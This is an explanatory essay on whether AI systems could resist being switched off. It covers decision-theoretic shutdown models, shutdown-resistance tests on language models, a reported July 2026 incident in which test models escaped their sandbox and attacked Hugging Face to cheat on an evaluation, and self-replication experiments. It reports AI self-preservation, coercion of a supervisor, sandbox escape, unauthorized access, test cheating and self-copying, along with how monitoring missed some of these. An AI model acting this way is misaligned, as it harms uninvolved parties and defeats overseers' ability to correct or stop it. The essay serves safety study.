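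A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting yields 10 and waiting yields 10 × (1 − $e$), which is less if the person might err and otherwise the same. If it is sure that the action is worth −20, it should switch itself off. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is meant to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so nobody would want the car to let the child switch it off.

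The robot also has less reason to wait as it learns. If experience raises its confidence in the action from 80% to 99%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting for a faultless person is worth 9.9. Waiting is then worse than acting if the person errs more than about 2% of the time, compared with 33% before. A machine that knows people's wishes well, or wrongly believes that it does, will defer only to a very reliable supervisor.

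Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. In simulations with a population of customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it less certain strengthened its reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn from elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more, and decide for itself.

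Later papers relax other assumptions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the robot may each see only part of the situation, and the robot can still always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the person's. That proof doesn't cover a robot that has read an error log its supervisor hasn't seen. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that when the person reasons imperfectly, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), gives two reasons why uncertainty may not be enough. An agent might place no value on learning, and even one that does might doubt that it will learn what people prefer.

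### What learning systems learn from interruptions

The robot in the game knows from the start that it has an off switch. A learning system could discover from experience that people sometimes stop it, and change its behaviour to avoid that. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the two tasks take equally long, going outside earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, though its owners wanted the boxes from outside and meant only to keep it dry.

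Whether a robot learns this lesson depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a score for each action in each situation, and after every step move the score towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

In both, $r$ is the reward the robot has just received, $s'$ is its new situation, $Q$ is the current score, and $\gamma$ again reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the score of the best action available in the new situation. Sarsa uses the score of the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced that action. Q-learning's score for the trip outside therefore still reflects what the robot could achieve there, while Sarsa's score falls with every interruption.

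Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if the effect of interruptions on what it learns fades over time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes such a system as learning to gather rewards optimally "if no interruptions were to occur again". Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it with a small change, updating the score with an action the system would have chosen itself instead of the one people forced on it.

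Their proof about Sarsa uses an agent that can earn 0.9 per step forever in a safe place, where people never interrupt it, or 1 per step on a route where they may. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so the safe place is worth 1.8 and the route is worth 2 without interruptions. When the chance of interruption is one half or more, the route is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task stays in the safe place.

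These results matter for language models because developers commonly train them on rewards with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of scores. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one where the agent can step on a button that disables its own interruption. The paper classes policy gradient, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes the problem.

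Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an ideal agent, able to learn to act well in any deterministic computable environment, can be safely interruptible. AIXI itself doesn't explore enough to be sure of learning the best behaviour, so they adapted a related agent that explores at random from time to time. Their result is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent will resist being switched off.

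The proofs cover only a narrow case, though. They treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's actions, after which it resumes its task. They also assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards, and they require the agent to sometimes carry on after someone presses the button early in training, so that it explores enough. A shutdown announced for two o'clock every morning might need a completely different solution, because the agent should then prepare its work for the break. The proofs also don't cover a model that has read about off switches in its training data and can plan to avoid being switched off before anyone has used the switch.

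### When an agent would prefer to end

Most versions of the instrumental argument assume that shutdown is the worst outcome for the agent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that, for AIXI-like agents, whether this is true depends on the range of reward values the designer chooses.

Some of the programs AIXI uses for its predictions stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to all possible observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the paper treats the missing 0.03 as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it never receives another observation. The three researchers proved that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, where its reward is always zero.

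An agent that already knows how its environment works and can earn rewards of 0.2 or 0.7 avoids any action that would certainly kill it, because death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives −0.8 and −0.3. In most models this shift wouldn't change the agent's behavior, because it would affect every option equally. Here death is still worth 0, which is now better than either reward, so the agent takes the first fatal action available. Martin and colleagues proved in general that such agents tend toward self-preservation when rewards are never negative and self-destruction when rewards are always negative.

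AIXI has to learn about its environment, and surviving is evidence that the environment is safe. Suppose an agent gives equal odds to a safe world and to one that kills it with a 10% chance at each step (the figures are invented). After it has survived 20 steps, the probability of the dangerous world has fallen from 50% to about 11%, because the agent had only a 12% chance of surviving that long there. It can never observe its own death, which would be decisive evidence that the world is dangerous. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. AIXI can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

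They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, making an agent destroy itself once it is competent enough to do so, although they admit that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way. They also caution that agents people can build may behave differently. But the zero point matters for agents other than AIXI too. A chess robot that lost points for each defeat and gained none for winning would do best to switch itself off. Most goals may favour staying on, but someone has to check what score an agent would get for being off under each goal.

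### Why a useful agent is hard to make indifferent

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) sets three requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why these requirements are difficult to combine.

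Thorstad explains the first theorem with an agent that can leave the button alone, lower the chance that someone presses it, or raise that chance. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, most of them standard in decision theory. For example, if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and it plans by working out what it would choose later. The most important assumption is that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake, only about what happens afterwards.

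Under these conditions, the agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the outcomes it expects from staying on and from shutting down. If it prefers staying on, it will reliably act to keep the button from being pressed. If it prefers shutting down, it will cause the button to be pressed. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, sums up the three theorems as a trade-off. An agent is more useful if it makes fine distinctions between outcomes and is patient about the future, but these qualities can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button.

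Thorstad thinks the theorem omits the most important event, a person's request for the shutdown. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but also prefer obeying a shutdown request to defying it. As in the off-switch game, the request is also evidence, because people who urgently want a system off have probably noticed something wrong.

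This shows that the theorem alone doesn't imply that the agent would defy a clear request. But his reply works only if the agent cares what people want, or at least takes their warnings as evidence about something it does care about. An off switch is hardly needed as a safeguard if the agent can be relied on to respect urgent requests. It is there partly in case training fails to produce such an agent, and Thornley's assumption is a reasonable one to plan for in that case.

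Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between lives of the same length. It would prefer two coins to one in a short life, and five coins to one in a long life, but would have no preference between any short life and any long one. This lack of preference has to be a gap, where the agent neither ranks one life above the other nor treats them as equal. If the agent were instead exactly indifferent between a short life with one coin and a long life with one coin, and also between that long life and a short life with two coins, it would have to be indifferent between one coin and two in a short life. It would then have no reason to collect coins.

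Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 by training agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes its life longer. They measured how evenly each agent chose between life lengths:

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l)\,\log_2\Pr(L=l)$$

$L$ is the length of the agent's life, and the sum covers every possible length $l$. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and an agent that picks one of them 90% of the time scores about 0.47. A second measure, usefulness, compares the coins an agent collected with the most it could have expected to collect in a life of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

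Thorstad argues that this second measure leaves out what an agent loses by being neutral. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a short life and 100 in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent chooses between them at random and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because it does as well as possible in whichever life it has. An ordinary agent would press the button and collect 100. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

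How much the loss matters depends on how the agent would extend its life. People don't want extra coins that come from blocking a shutdown, but if the agent would recharge its battery instead, the method wastes coins they do want unless someone else keeps the battery charged. Also, no one has yet shown that preferences trained in a grid world would persist in a system that handles a wide range of tasks.

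Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also use preferences with gaps, but combine them with values on unequal scales, so that respecting a shutdown instruction would be infinitely more important than any task. No amount of useful work could then justify evading the instruction. This has a drawback too, because an agent that followed it literally would give up any amount of work for the smallest reduction in its chance of disobeying.

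### Shutdown tests on language models

Since 2025 researchers have also tested trained models directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported one such test when it released Claude 4 that year. The model could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and it tried to coerce the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown. The test shows that such behaviour can occur, but one case is little evidence of how common it is.

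Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organization that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, measured how often 13 leading models resisted being shut down. Thorstad calls theirs the most comprehensive assessment so far. Each model requested maths problems one at a time from a list. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

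Without an instruction to allow it, three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction said that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

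The models' instructions help explain the high initial rates. The researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think that the shutdown mattered, so a model that simply put the task first would resist. This explanation fits Grok 4 less well, because it kept resisting after the researchers had told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that ambiguity explains much of the effect. When they added to the strengthened instruction that complying meant continuing to request problems as before, the three leading models they tested no longer resisted at all. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is strong evidence against a survival drive in these models, since a model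 that valued its own existence should have resisted more on learning this.

Thorstad draws a similar conclusion and adds other reasons for caution. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, so the test can't show what they would do when the stakes are high. It was also only one study of one task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one of the 13 models. He reads the results for the other 12 as, if anything, evidence against widespread resistance.

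The DeepMind explanation is probably right about the cause, but it is only partly reassuring, because a model that misjudges which instruction matters more still keeps itself running. In an emergency, an operator may type a short command in the middle of a long task, without explaining the reasons or saying how to comply. Even the 2% failure rate that remained for o3 and Grok 4 under their most effective instructions would be high for a dependable safeguard. However, someone could usually try again or cut the power, since none of these tests required a model to copy itself to another machine.

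The models that resisted in the Palisade test all date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The tests have also become harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model might comply because it has recognized a safety test, or resist because the set-up looks like a puzzle it is meant to beat. Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic and checking how models behave in ordinary work. Until they do, a 0% resistance rate on a familiar shutdown test is weak evidence that a newer model would allow a real shutdown.

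## Whether it could take control of other systems and copy itself

Steps 1 and 3 of the shutdown argument are that the system could learn to control other machines on a network and that it could copy itself to them. The shutdown tests measured only what models do when someone tries to stop them on a single computer. Most of the evidence on both abilities came from laboratories until July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems.

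### Four abilities

To spread by taking over machines, a system would have to reach another machine, control it, set up a working copy of itself there, and keep that copy running.

An AI system might be able to reach a device without being able to control it, or control it without being able to copy itself there. An office printer is a reachable device, meaning a machine that the system could affect over a network, because any laptop on the office network can send it a document. A program controls the printer if it can make the printer do things that the owner hasn't allowed, such as passing on the documents in its memory. Even full control wouldn't let a large AI model copy itself there, because the printer has far too little memory to run one. That would take a host device, which has enough memory and computing power to run a copy. A powerful server might be a host device, but a copy on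 it would disappear if a technician wiped the server.

Each ability needs its own evidence:

| Ability | What would establish it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Network records show the system's messages arriving at a machine outside its permitted area | The system describes how it might get there |
| Controlling | The machine carries out the system's commands without its owner's permission | The machine answers an ordinary request |
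| Copying | A second model works on the new machine, even after someone switches off the first | A file of weights arrives but never runs |
| Persisting | The copy still works after ordinary maintenance and after people have tried to remove it | The copy runs for a few minutes while nobody is looking for it |

Researchers can supply some of these abilities themselves, so an experiment may test only one or two. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites an experiment from 2025 in which a freely available model copied itself in 70% of attempts after researchers gave it direct access to the target machine. This is evidence that the model could copy itself, but not that it could take control of another machine.

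The paper also distinguishes the ability to replicate from the inclination to try. A model that copies itself because a researcher told it to shows only the ability. There is also some evidence of inclination. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers when they learned they would be replaced.

### The July 2026 incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data sets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could attack software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do at full strength. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems.

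Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, date the models' first attempts to escape their sandbox to about 9 July. The models got out, moved through OpenAI's systems and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and attacked it from 11 to 13 July with tens of thousands of automated actions.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and it made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, at least five days after the attack ended. It announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

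OpenAI could have found out sooner. According to its late-August technical report, which Axios summarizes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call investigated and decided the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines behind its live service, and took complete control of at least one. They also obtained login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud on 19 July, nearly a week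 after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

The harm to the public seems to have been small. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models, which other people download and run. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected its partners' or customers' data.

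No model is known to have copied itself. Covino and colleagues, Booth and Axios all describe models that broke into systems and took information. None of them reports that a model set up a working copy anywhere, though none expressly rules it out. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, so they didn't cover the access that agents gained on 19 July.

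The public evidence about the incident shows that AI models can reach and control other people's machines without human direction, but not that they can copy themselves there. This matters for shutdown because, if no copy existed elsewhere, the attack still depended on models that OpenAI was running, and OpenAI could have ended it by stopping its own test. Like Wiener's factory owner, OpenAI had a working switch but didn't know it was time to use it.

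### Loss of control, or cheating on a test

Booth reports that observers saw the incident as the first real case of humans losing control of an AI system. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. He told Stokel-Walker that the system had not run amok, because "it was asked to do something, and it did it", and that it had done so by cheating.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, partly answered Stokel-Walker. He agreed that "rogue" doesn't have to mean a model has developed malicious goals. But he thought the word fitted a system that had gone so far beyond what OpenAI intended, since breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

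The two men disagree more about what counts as losing control than about the facts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The July incident meets that definition, whatever the models' motives, but not a stricter one that requires people to be unable to stop the system, because Hugging Face stopped the attack and nobody has reported that the models resisted being switched off.

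Uuk and colleagues also describe a scale that Charlotte Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025. It grades cases by severity and by how hard their consequences are to interrupt. A "deviation" scores low on both, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, and a "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. An attack that lasted three days and did limited damage belongs near the bottom of this scale.

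Woodward is probably right about the motive. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete its tests, and what they took from Hugging Face helped them score higher. But this isn't very reassuring, because a system that attacks an uninvolved company to pass a test can do harm without aiming to survive or gain power, and it might take similar shortcuts when pursuing other goals.

The cheating also seems to have been partly a learned habit. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly looked for ways to get around their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some were rewarded for it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news account of the company's technical report, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the match between what developers intend and what a system pursues. Developers may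 be able to train such a habit out of a model, but they have to notice it first. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not, by default, monitor the system on which it evaluated models.

Other laboratories have had similar incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run a security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

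People played a larger part in earlier cases than in these. Covino and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude carried out most of the operations under human direction. They also mention a later Claude model that escaped from a sandbox after a simulated user told it to, but didn't go on to attack anyone else.

AISI saw the behaviour in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, which shows that it wasn't peculiar to one company's test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and a security challenge to solve, and had switched off some of their safety filters, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

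### How replication scores have changed

AISI uses a set of 20 tests called RepliBench to measure models' progress towards copying themselves. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy on it, and keeping access to that computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

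The models' results differed greatly between stages. The best models did well on simplified tasks that involved getting money and computing power, which come early in the process. They did worse at setting up copies and keeping them running, the two abilities that matter most to whether a model could be switched off. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

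The chances of passing each stage multiply, as they do for the steps of the shutdown argument. A system with, say, a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four in only about 13% of its attempts. If it can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 75%. But repeated attempts help much less if the failures have a common cause. A model that lacks the skill to keep a copy running will fail at that stage every time. Each failed attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice.

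AISI designed the tests to identify models that probably can't replicate because they can't do the component tasks, but a model that can do all of them might still fail to put them together. Scores near zero were therefore good evidence of safety in 2023. Scores of 60% give much less reassurance, though even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself outside the laboratory.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 reached a similar conclusion. Bengio and colleagues found that models still couldn't reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. In at least one laboratory study, a model had copied code and weights to new servers when it had the chance, but the researchers had only presented these files to it as its own. Bengio and colleagues judged that such demonstrations were still far from a system that could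 keep running despite efforts to stop it.

They also judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long, because they lost track of their progress and coped badly with unexpected obstacles. This part of the assessment soon looked out of date. In the July incident, the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued one objective for days through several companies' systems.

In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that models had copied themselves from one test machine to another without human help. In October, Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, and concluded that they might be only months away from doing so.

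In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) describes one of Anthropic's experiments, in which researchers ran a freely available Google model with 26 billion weights on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it very slowly.

In another experiment, the researchers built a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like household devices, and told an AI system on one of them to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a larger freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the individual steps but couldn't complete the sequence. Their success rate at setting up a model did rise over successive generations of copies, from 45% at first to as much as 84% later.

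Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had set up the experiment to succeed. The researchers' software started the AI programs, which had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. He said that even under these conditions, the experiment didn't show what the headlines suggested.

His description is accurate, but the experiment still shows that a freely available model could carry out the copying itself. It gives almost no evidence about whether the model could take control of the machines, because they were open, and no evidence about whether it was inclined to copy itself, because it was following instructions. The larger weakness is that no single model did everything. Anthropic showed a small model running on cheap devices and a larger model spreading across imitation ones.

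Anthropic's forecast has the same limitation. The researchers estimated from how fast small models have been improving that one could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Even if they are right, that model would only be able to pass the simplified test, and it would still have to get into machines that their owners had protected.

Uuk and colleagues, whose review also dates from October 2026, were more cautious. They examined 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, and three of the reviewers independently rated how well each study measured its subject. They classed autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies they had on it gave conflicting results. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so their rating does not reflect the later experiments or the July incident. They note that they chose studies partly for their influence. This probably favoured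 striking positive results, but the evidence on replication was still inconclusive.

### Obstacles to copying

The size of leading models is the most obvious obstacle to their copying themselves. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights needs 5,000 gigabytes of memory, as much as 1,250 of Anthropic's television boxes combined. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than four and a half days, compared with about 35 minutes for the 26-billion-weight model. Models this large must run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down.

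This obstacle remains for the leading models. But it has become a weaker reason to think that no model could copy itself, because smaller models keep gaining abilities that only larger ones used to have. AISI found in 2025 that freely available models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. Anyone can download a freely available model and run it where no company can switch it off.

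A small model that spread would still have to get past defenders, who might be using much stronger models. But they don't always have that advantage. Covino and colleagues report that Hugging Face said restrictions on leading commercial models had hampered its defence in July.

The related objection that hardware is scarce has changed in a similar way. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 15 boxes together produced less than half a token (a word or part of a word) per second. If setting up one copy took 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands (an invented figure), the boxes would need more than 27 hours, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of a day or more per copy.

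Large numbers of devices wouldn't make up for this. Anthropic compared its scenario with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, and estimated that together they had about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Weak hardware would therefore limit what the copies could do more than whether they could exist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a leading company's computing power, and copies on television boxes would have far less.

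Money and identity checks are obstacles mainly for a system that has to rent computers. Money already looked like a weak obstacle in 2025, when the best models did well at the simplified financial tasks, though AISI used imitation payment services where it could. Identity checks were a stronger obstacle, and Bengio and colleagues still counted them as a real barrier in February 2026. But a system that takes over other people's machines doesn't need a bank account or an identity document, and neither does an agent that a company has already given access to its cloud account. Bengio and colleagues point out that such an agent has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

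A spreading model would also be easy to notice. Stanciuc reports that it would have to send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect. AISI's security team discovered its own incident in July by noticing unusual data transfers. This obstacle has weakened less than the others because even a highly skilled model has to transfer its weights, although a smaller model's transfers are harder to notice. Detection also depends on someone watching and recognizing what they see; OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue.

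Anthropic expects such copies to spread slowly. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company as saying they would still be "challenging to shut down" because there is no central point at which to do it. The experiments offer little direct support for this second prediction, because they tested whether a model could set up copies, not whether people could find and remove them.

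For reaching and controlling machines, the July incident largely answered another objection a sceptic could have raised in 2025, that success in a test is weak evidence of what would happen in the open world. The agents got into Hugging Face, a real company that hadn't agreed to take part. No comparable event is known for copying or persisting. In Anthropic's network, the researchers chose the machines, left them open and told the model to spread.

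Better experiments can only partly close this gap. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they reviewed gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use, and they suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to provide such grounds for the most dangerous abilities. A laboratory can build a more realistic imitation of the internet, with defenders who look for the copies and try to delete them, but it can't responsibly release a self-copying model onto the real internet to see whether anyone can remove it. Direct evidence that a copy can persist there would most likely come from an accident or a crime, so the lack of such evidence is only a weak reason to think that copies can't persist.

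## What switching off means once there are many copies

Nobody has yet had to remove a spreading AI model from the open internet. But people have been removing other self-spreading programs since 1988, and epidemiologists have a simple way to calculate whether removal can keep up with spread. That experience and that calculation are both relevant to the premise missing between steps 4 and 5 of the shutdown argument, that people could not find and remove copies faster than new ones appear. Applying them first requires a definition of "off".

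### Four levels of "off"

Suppose an agent runs an online lamp shop, where it answers customers, sets prices and orders stock. Its owner could switch it off at four levels:

- **One process.** The owner closes the program that answers customers. The program that sets prices keeps running on the same server.
- **One machine.** The owner cuts the power to the server. The shop rents two more servers, each with its own copy of the agent, in case one fails.
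- **Every copy.** The owner stops all three servers and makes sure that no backup restarts them. This is shutdown in the sense used so far.
- **Everything the agent set in motion.** Yesterday the agent ordered 5,000 lamps, hired a photographer and scheduled a discount email for tonight. The owner has to cancel all of these too.

People who talk about pulling the plug usually mean switching off a single machine that runs the AI, and most users can't do even that. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the most powerful models run in company data centres, so turning off a phone doesn't stop them.

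The fourth level raises the question of what counts as the system. In *Stopping Superintelligence*, the writer Tim Tyler argues that people must answer this before they can specify an off state. A person's body has an obvious boundary, but a machine can build other machines or subcontract its work. If someone tells it to stop, these helpers may continue the original job. The machine may have built or hired them simply to be more effective, without intending to survive its own shutdown.

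"Off" is also hard to define. Tyler notes that if it means the machine must never act after a certain date, the machine might destroy itself to make sure, with side effects for anyone nearby. The designers also have to decide whether the machine's goals should cover what happens after that date. If they do, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to carry on its work, but if they don't, it has no reason to avoid problems that appear later, such as waste that starts to leak the following year.

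Tyler proposes that the machine wind down before anyone switches it off. It would stop any machines it had built, treating them as parts of itself, and tell its subcontractors to stop work. He considers this fairly easy to engineer, but he assumes designers can give the machine whatever goals they choose, which developers can't yet do reliably. His list of helpers is useful even without this assumption, because the owner of the lamp shop could keep a record of every order and contract the agent makes.

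Such a record might still miss some effects. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how harmful behaviour could spread between AI sessions through the text of their conversations, without anyone copying weights. One agent's notes could lead another agent, perhaps running a different model, to continue a harmful task, and deleting every copy of the first model would leave those notes in place. The paper's experiments measured how often agents did harm in selected test tasks, so they don't show how often such behaviour would start in ordinary use.

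### Six properties that make something hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut, a co-author of the paper behind AISI's RepliBench tests, whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In an essay based on his answer, he set aside whether the AI would resist and listed six properties that make anything hard to stop, all of which also occur outside computing.

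The simplest difficulty is speed. A flash flood can arrive before people have time to use their defences. Harm can also go unnoticed, as in a coup by officers who seem loyal until the day they act. Sourbut regards speed and late detection as two sides of one problem, since an early warning can make up for a slow response. In the July 2026 incident, the problem was late detection, not speed.

A robust system survives the loss of any single part, as an ant colony survives the deaths of many of its ants. Software engineers try to build systems like this, and they plan for someone cutting the power to some of their machines. A company that wants a dependable kill switch is therefore also paying staff to keep its service running through most of the things a kill switch might do.

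Dependence protects large banks, because closing one hurts its customers, who have a reason to oppose the closure. Defence protects an army, which can fight back or deter people from trying to disband it. Expansion makes a wildfire hard to put out, because it may be small enough to miss at first and too large to surround an hour later. Sourbut pays special attention to expansion because it tends to bring the other properties with it. For example, a system with many copies can survive losing some of them, and more people may come to rely on it.

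Any one of the six can be enough. Speed, robustness and dependence can result from ordinary business decisions, without any effort by the AI to protect itself. Sourbut expected dependence to cause the first difficulties, partly because people become attached to AI companions. Expansion by the system itself requires the copying abilities that laboratories have been testing. This expansion is also the easiest of the six properties to treat mathematically.

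### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, $R$, is the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same measure for the average number of people one infected person infects.

If $R$ is 0.9, the first copy makes 0.9 copies on average, those make 0.81, and so on. The expected total, including the first copy, is

$$1+R+R^2+R^3+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-R}\qquad\text{when } R<1$$

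The expected total is 10 copies at $R=0.9$ and about 1.1 at $R=0.1$. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* uses these two values to compare a disease almost adapted to people with a poorly adapted one. Both outbreaks die out, but a small increase in $R$, from 0.9 to 1.1, removes the limit on the expected total.

At $R=2$ the number of copies doubles in each generation, so one copy becomes 1,024 in the tenth. To reverse this growth, defenders have to catch enough copies before they reproduce. If they catch a share $c$ of each generation, the reproduction number falls to $R(1-c)$, which is below 1 only when

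$$c>1-\frac{1}{R}$$

At $R=2$, defenders need to catch more than half. A single large clean-up is much less effective. If they remove 99% of a million copies and then stop, the remaining 10,000 will grow to 1.28 million after seven doublings.

| Reproduction number | Share to catch in every generation | Generations to recover from a single 99% removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | More than 9% | About 48 |
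| 2 | More than 50% | About 7 |
| 5 | More than 80% | About 3 |
| 10 | More than 90% | 2 |

Steady effort matters more than one impressive operation. If defenders caught 60% of every generation, a reproduction number of $R=2$ would fall to 0.8, and after 62 generations a million copies would dwindle to about one. How long that takes depends on the program. A small worm can complete a generation in minutes, but Anthropic estimated that its television boxes would need a day or more per copy, so 62 generations would take at least two months.

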